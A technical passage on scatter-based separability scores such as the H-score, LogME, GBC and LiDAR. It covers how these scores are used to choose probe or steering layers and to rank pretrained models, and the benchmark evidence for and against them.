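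When each class contains several formats, one can control for format by subtracting each format's average activation before computing the measure, or by computing the measure separately within each format. If every class has its own format, both corrections remove all the signal, and only new data can show whether the measure reflects class or format.

The labels in the routing study may have a milder version of this problem. Each pool combines several benchmarks, and some are much harder than others. Suppose a target model answers 90% of questions in one benchmark correctly and 30% in another of equal size. A score that only identified the benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting correct answers. $J$ would then rank a layer highly if it clearly separated the benchmarks, even if that layer contained little information about which questions within each benchmark the model would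 get right.

Another test in the study suggests that differences between benchmarks could matter. The mixed pool includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The full router, a neural network trained on activations from layers selected by $J$, had an average AUROC of 0.88 on the whole pool. When Varshney and colleagues left that exam out of training and tested only on its questions, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The router might have relied on differences between benchmarks, or it might have learned something about difficulty that didn't carry over to an unfamiliar exam. Computing $J$ within each benchmark would help distinguish these explanations and would show whether the best layer changes.

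Lee and colleagues tested whether answer length could explain the separation between correct and hallucinated answers. Length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61, and correcting for it changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003. Length therefore explains little of the separation, although differences in style could still contribute.

### Separability and steering

Some researchers also use separability to choose the layer at which to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A layer that works well for probing may not work well for steering, because a probe can use any activation that correlates with the label, whereas steering works only if later layers respond to the change.

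Lee and colleagues tested this for two directions at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B. They added different multiples of each direction to the activations and measured how often the model preferred the correct answer to TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions. Along the mean difference, this share changed steadily with the size and sign of the multiple, over a range of 5.8 percentage points. The largest positive and negative multiples moved it above and below the range for ten random vectors, which was 32.1% to 34.2%.

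The logistic probe's direction had a much weaker effect, and the share varied only between 32.5% and 33.0%, with no steady trend. Yet the ridge probe separated the classes much better than the mean difference at that layer, with an AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.815. The probe's direction subtracts noise that overlaps with the signal, which improves classification but may not change anything the model uses to choose an answer.

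This experiment compared directions within one layer of one model, on one dataset. Still, the direction that classified better was the weaker intervention, which is a reason to be careful about choosing a steering layer by its Fisher ratio or probe AUROC. The conceptor study also distinguishes classification from intervention, and uses the link between its quota and probe performance to suggest hypotheses about where to probe. Finding the layers where steering works requires changing the activations at each candidate layer and measuring the model's behaviour.

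## Ranking pretrained models with scatter-based scores

Researchers also use scatter measures to choose a pretrained model. Someone who wants to classify tweets or medical scans can download thousands of networks, but fine-tuning each one (training all its weights further on the new task) takes too long. Since 2019 researchers have proposed many "transferability scores", which they compute from a model's activations on the new task without fine-tuning it. They have tested these scores on a much larger scale than the layer measures, and the results depend heavily on which models they compare.

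### The H-score

Yajie Bao and colleagues introduced the H-score in 2019. It is

$$H=\text{tr}(T^{-1}S_B),$$

where $T$ is the total covariance, which for two equally common classes is $S_W+\frac14\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying $T$ by $S_W^{-1}\delta$ gives $(1+\Delta^2/4)\,\delta$, so $T^{-1}\delta$ is $S_W^{-1}\delta$ divided by $1+\Delta^2/4$. Therefore

$$H=\tfrac14\,\delta^\top T^{-1}\delta=\frac{\Delta^2/4}{1+\Delta^2/4}.$$

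The H-score is 0.2 at $\Delta$ = 1, 0.5 at $\Delta$ = 2 and 0.8 at $\Delta$ = 4. It always rises with $\Delta$, so it ranks representations in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. It also equals the $R^2$ of a least-squares regression of the labels on the activations.

*PACTran* (2022), which proposes a rival score, argues that the H-score is optimal only for least squares, which people rarely use for classification. This limitation matters little for a linear probe on two balanced classes, since least squares gives the same direction as LDA.

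Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S_W^{-1}S_B$ contributes $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ to the H-score, so no direction can add more than 1 and the maximum with $C$ classes is $C-1$. This helps in the earlier three-class example, where $\text{tr}(S_W^{-1}S_B)$ was 8 both for the triangle of means and for the arrangement with two coinciding means. The H-score is 1.6 for the triangle, which allows over 98% accuracy, and 0.89 for the other arrangement, which allows at most 67%.

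### Small samples and shrinkage

Like the plug-in distance, the H-score is too high when data are limited. For identical classes its average is $(C-1)\,d/(n-1)$, so two identical classes with 500 examples in total and 100 dimensions score about 0.2, as if $\Delta$ were 1. Once there are at least $n-1$ independent coordinates, least squares can fit any labels perfectly, so the original H-score, which uses a pseudoinverse of $T$, equals $C-1$ for every model and every labelling.

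Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, showed that small samples can greatly inflate the H-score. In their simulated data, with ten classes and 1,000 dimensions, the small-sample estimate was about 75 times the true value. The H-score can't exceed 9 with ten classes, so the true value must have been about 0.12 or less.

Their remedy replaces $T$ with its Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage version $T_a$ and multiplies $S_B$ by $1-a$:

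$$H_a=\text{tr}\big(T_a^{-1}(1-a)S_B\big).$$

As in shrinkage LDA, this amounts to adding a ridge term $\lambda I$ to $T$. For two balanced classes, the formula in terms of $\Delta$ still holds if $S_W+\lambda I$ replaces $S_W$. The shrinkage H-score therefore has the same biases as the shrunken distance.

One test kept the model fixed and compared 50 tasks, each with 50 images from each of five random CIFAR-100 categories. The score had to predict the accuracy of a linear probe, a new final layer trained on frozen features. Shrinkage raised the Pearson correlation between score and accuracy from 0.03 to 0.87 with ResNet50 features and from −0.14 to 0.81 with VGG19 features. One would expect correlations near zero from the original score, because with 250 images and thousands of coordinates per image, it equals 4 for every task, apart from rounding errors.

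Choosing among models was harder. Across nine networks, the shrinkage score had a correlation of only 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and 0.28 on CIFAR-10. The networks' scores had different biases because their activations ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions and the amount of shrinkage varied. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly projected all activations to 128 dimensions before computing the score, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.94. Shrinkage alone therefore gave a large gain for comparing tasks, but comparing models also required activations with the same number of dimensions.

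Random projection penalizes wider networks, though. Under isotropic noise, it keeps on average $128/d$ of $\Delta^2$, which is an eighth for the narrowest network and a thirty-second for the widest. This penalty is probably smaller for real activations, which usually have most of their variance in far fewer directions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also compared tasks with between 2 and 100 classes, using "relative accuracy", which is the number of classes $C$ times the accuracy, minus 1. Its correlation with the shrinkage score was 0.97 or 0.98. But relative accuracy tends to grow with $C$. It is 8 for a ten-class task with 90% accuracy and 69 for a 100-class task with 70% accuracy. The H-score's maximum also grows with $C$, so much of this correlation may come from the number of classes. Comparisons between layers avoid this problem because every layer is scored on the same labels.

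### LogME and the other scores

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, also starts from a linear fit of the labels. Let $F$ hold one activation per row, and suppose the labels are $y=Fw+\text{noise}$, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior over the weights $w$. LogME uses the probability of the labels averaged over all possible weights,

$$p(y\mid F)=\int p(y\mid F,w)\,p(w)\,dw,$$

with the two variances chosen to make it as large as possible. The score is the logarithm per example, and with several classes it is the average over one such fit per class. A perfect fit to noise raises the H-score but doesn't necessarily raise LogME, because only a small share of the possible weights achieve that fit.

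The self-challenging Fisher score (SFDA) projects the activations onto directions that separate the classes, fits a Gaussian to each class there, and sums the log-probabilities of the correct labels. The self-challenging step emphasizes hard examples. With few examples per class, the projection can collapse each class to a single point. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found cases where SFDA gave all the candidate models the same score.

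The Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC) measures how much the classes overlap. It fits a separate Gaussian to each class and computes the distance

$$B=\frac{\Delta^2}{8}+\frac12\ln\frac{\det S_W}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_0\,\det\Sigma_1}}$$

between every pair, where $S_W$ is the average of the pair's two covariances. The overlap is $e^{-B}$. If the covariances are equal, the second term vanishes and the overlap depends only on $\Delta$. Otherwise GBC also rewards differences in spread that a linear probe can't use. In the Ringnorm problem, where the best linear classifier reaches 77%, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 2.2. Most of the measured distance would then say nothing about how well a linear probe can do.

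### Twenty language models on six tasks

In *Choose Your Transformer*, Garbas, Ploner and Akbik (2024) ran the most relevant early test on language models. They fine-tuned 20 models, including BERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, on three text classification tasks and three named entity recognition tasks, then checked how well methods that need less compute than fine-tuning predicted the fine-tuned performance. One of these methods was the shrinkage version of the H-score.

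The table gives Pearson correlations averaged over the six tasks. "Layer average" means that the score was computed from a text's activations averaged over all layers.

| Method | Last layer | Layer average | Highest-scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.60 | 0.84 | not reported |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| H-score | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| LogME | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

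Averaging over layers greatly improved every method. ELECTRA, for instance, looked poor on the entity tasks when judged by its last layer, but its earlier layers were much better. Garbas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can use those earlier features because residual connections carry them to the output. The difference between the H-score and LogME is too small to mean much, because with 20 models, a correlation of 0.88 on one task has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.95.

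The scores were also faster to compute. For BERT on the largest task, fine-tuning took 1,515 seconds, linear probing 747 and the H-score 75. Over 98% of the estimation time was spent running the model, so the probe was slow mainly because it was trained for up to 50 passes over the data.

The correlations here are with fine-tuned performance. Fine-tuning alters the activations, so a model may do well after fine-tuning even if a linear probe does poorly on its frozen activations. If the target had been probe accuracy, the linear probe would have had a correlation of 1 by definition. The H-score's higher correlation (0.88, against the probe's 0.84) therefore isn't evidence that it measures linear separability better than a probe does.

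The results do limit how far the H-score and the probe could have disagreed. If they have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same target, the correlation between them must lie in the range

$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, both correlations were 0.91 with the layer average, so the correlation between the H-score and probe accuracy was at least 0.66. On CrossNER, an entity task, the figures were 0.88 and 0.70, so that correlation could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.96. A score can predict fine-tuning well without predicting probe accuracy well.

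Less evidence links these scores directly to probes. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, trained linear probes on random subsets of the coordinates of 170 vision models. On all six datasets, a higher LogME was associated with less variation between the probes, but this result concerns the probes' consistency, not their accuracy.

### LiDAR

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR*, did use linear-probe accuracy as the target, and their score needs no labels. They wanted to compare versions of an image model trained without labels, for instance with different learning rates. Their method treats each image as its own class. The examples of that class are altered views of the image, such as crops or partly masked copies. From about 1,000 images with 50 views each, they compute

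$$S_W^{-1/2}\,S_B\,S_W^{-1/2},$$

which has the same eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ as $S_W^{-1}S_B$. LiDAR is the effective rank of this matrix,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

which is roughly the number of directions that distinguish the images from one another.

An older score, RankMe, computes the effective rank of the activations without using classes. Thilak and colleagues point out that a linear map can change the ordinary covariance spectrum arbitrarily. The eigenvalues of $S_W^{-1}S_B$ don't have this weakness, apart from the effect of a small constant that LiDAR adds to $S_W$ for stability.

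The reported measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The table compares the scores for four training methods, with all probes trained on ImageNet.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, systematic settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
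| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The VICReg comparison is especially useful because all its models were trained for the same length of time. For I-JEPA with random settings, each point was a checkpoint saved during training, so part of the agreement may reflect improvement over time.

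In that I-JEPA experiment, a high correlation with probe accuracy also did not guarantee a good choice of model. RankMe on altered views had the highest tau, 0.90, but the model it picked had a probe accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 69.0% for the best available model. LiDAR picked a model with 61.2% accuracy, or one with 66.9% when the score was computed from a second, slowly updated copy of the network.

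Thilak and colleagues compared only models trained with the same method, and they saw some negative correlations for high-dimensional VICReg embeddings. A more basic problem is that LiDAR would equal 1 at every layer if it were computed from the labels of the usual two-class probe. LiDAR is an effective rank, which depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, and with two classes only one eigenvalue is nonzero. It measures how many distinctions a representation makes, but not how large they are relative to the noise.

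### Benchmarks since 2025

*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) casts doubt on the standard way of testing transferability scores. It examines a popular benchmark of 11 image networks, seven of them ResNets or DenseNets of various sizes. ResNet-152 came first on eight of ten datasets. A fixed ranking that ignores the data and mostly puts larger networks first had an average weighted Kendall's tau of 0.91 with fine-tuned accuracy. (The weighted version gives more weight to pairs that include a top model.) The average was 0.57 for LogME, 0.55 for the H-score, 0.45 for SFDA and 0.01 for GBC.

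When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, the correlations for most scores dropped sharply, and every score had a tau below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. A shared trend with depth can inflate correlations across layers in the same way. The language-model comparison may have a similar weakness, as Singh and colleagues note that RoBERTa performed best on every task in an earlier test of LogME on text.

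*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 42,000 experiments with 23 scores. One part compares 11 networks, including four transformers, and uses at most one network from each ResNet-like or DenseNet design. Five of its datasets also appear in Singh and colleagues' benchmark, and both studies report weighted Kendall's tau between each score and performance after fine-tuning. The following values are averages over those five datasets.

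| Score | Singh and colleagues | Sorkhei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H-score | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| LogME | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| SFDA | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| GBC | −0.01 | 0.49 |

GBC goes from worst to best. On CIFAR-100 alone, the H-score falls from 0.80 to 0.22, while GBC rises from 0.09 to 0.83. The target images are the same, so the change most likely comes from the candidate networks, although differences in fine-tuning or in how each team computed the scores could also contribute. A ranking of scores from one set of models can't be assumed to hold for another.

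The best scatter score also depended on which property of the data changed. LogME and the H-score were the best of the existing scores when only the style of the images changed, for example from photographs to sketches, but both were ineffective when only the number of classes changed. Part of that failure is probably because the H-score's maximum rises as classes are added, while accuracy usually falls.

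Sorkhei and colleagues recommend a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, which labels each held-out image by a vote of the 200 most similar training images. It was the only method with a positive average correlation in every setting. Because it uses held-out images, it also avoids the inflation of scores computed on the data used to fit them. But nearest neighbours did worst in the language-model study, with an average correlation of 0.14 on the last layer. A few high-variance dimensions may have dominated the distances between texts, though neither study tests this.

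Claßen and colleagues studied a different source of instability, the sample of target images. They ranked ResNet-18 networks with different pretraining data on eight medical tasks, repeating the ranking on several random subsets of each task's training images. Of the seven scores they tested, the H-score appeared to give the least stable rankings. None of the scores agreed well with the networks' ranking after fine-tuning, by either accuracy or AUROC.

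The study's smallest dataset, of breast ultrasound scans, has 546 training images, and ResNet-18 produces 512 features for each image. At that size, the H-score without shrinkage would average 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 for two classes with identical distributions. If the study used that version, the score could barely distinguish good models from bad ones, and on the smaller subsets it would be 1 for every model.

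The fine-tuned ranking was also unreliable as a target. On the breast scans, a network pretrained on colon tissue ranked second by AUROC but eleventh by accuracy. The AUROCs on these scans ranged from 0.839 to 0.916, but each has a standard error of about 0.03 because there were only 156 test images. On a blood-cell task, every network reached at least 0.99. Much of the order in such rankings is noise, so a low correlation with them doesn't show that a score is poor.

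### LOES and the ridge fit

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) applies related ideas to the layers of a single model. Its method, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), picks several layers for a classifier to use together. It fits a ridge regression from each layer to the labels and favours layers with a small error, evenly spread variance and little overlap with the layers already chosen. With three or more classes, it also favours layers where the class means form large triangles.

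The triangle term does not include within-class scatter. Doubling every activation quadruples the triangle's area without making the classes easier to separate, so this term is a weaker guide to probe accuracy than a Fisher ratio.

The regression error is closer to the subject, because it is nearly the H-score in another form. With $C$ equally common classes and a negligible penalty, the total squared error at the first step is

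$$\frac{n}{C}\,(C-1-H),$$

so the layer with the smallest error is the one with the highest H-score. Batra and colleagues report consistent gains over standard baselines in several kinds of data. Those gains come from the whole method, including its use of several layers, so they don't establish how well the H-score would pick a layer for one probe.
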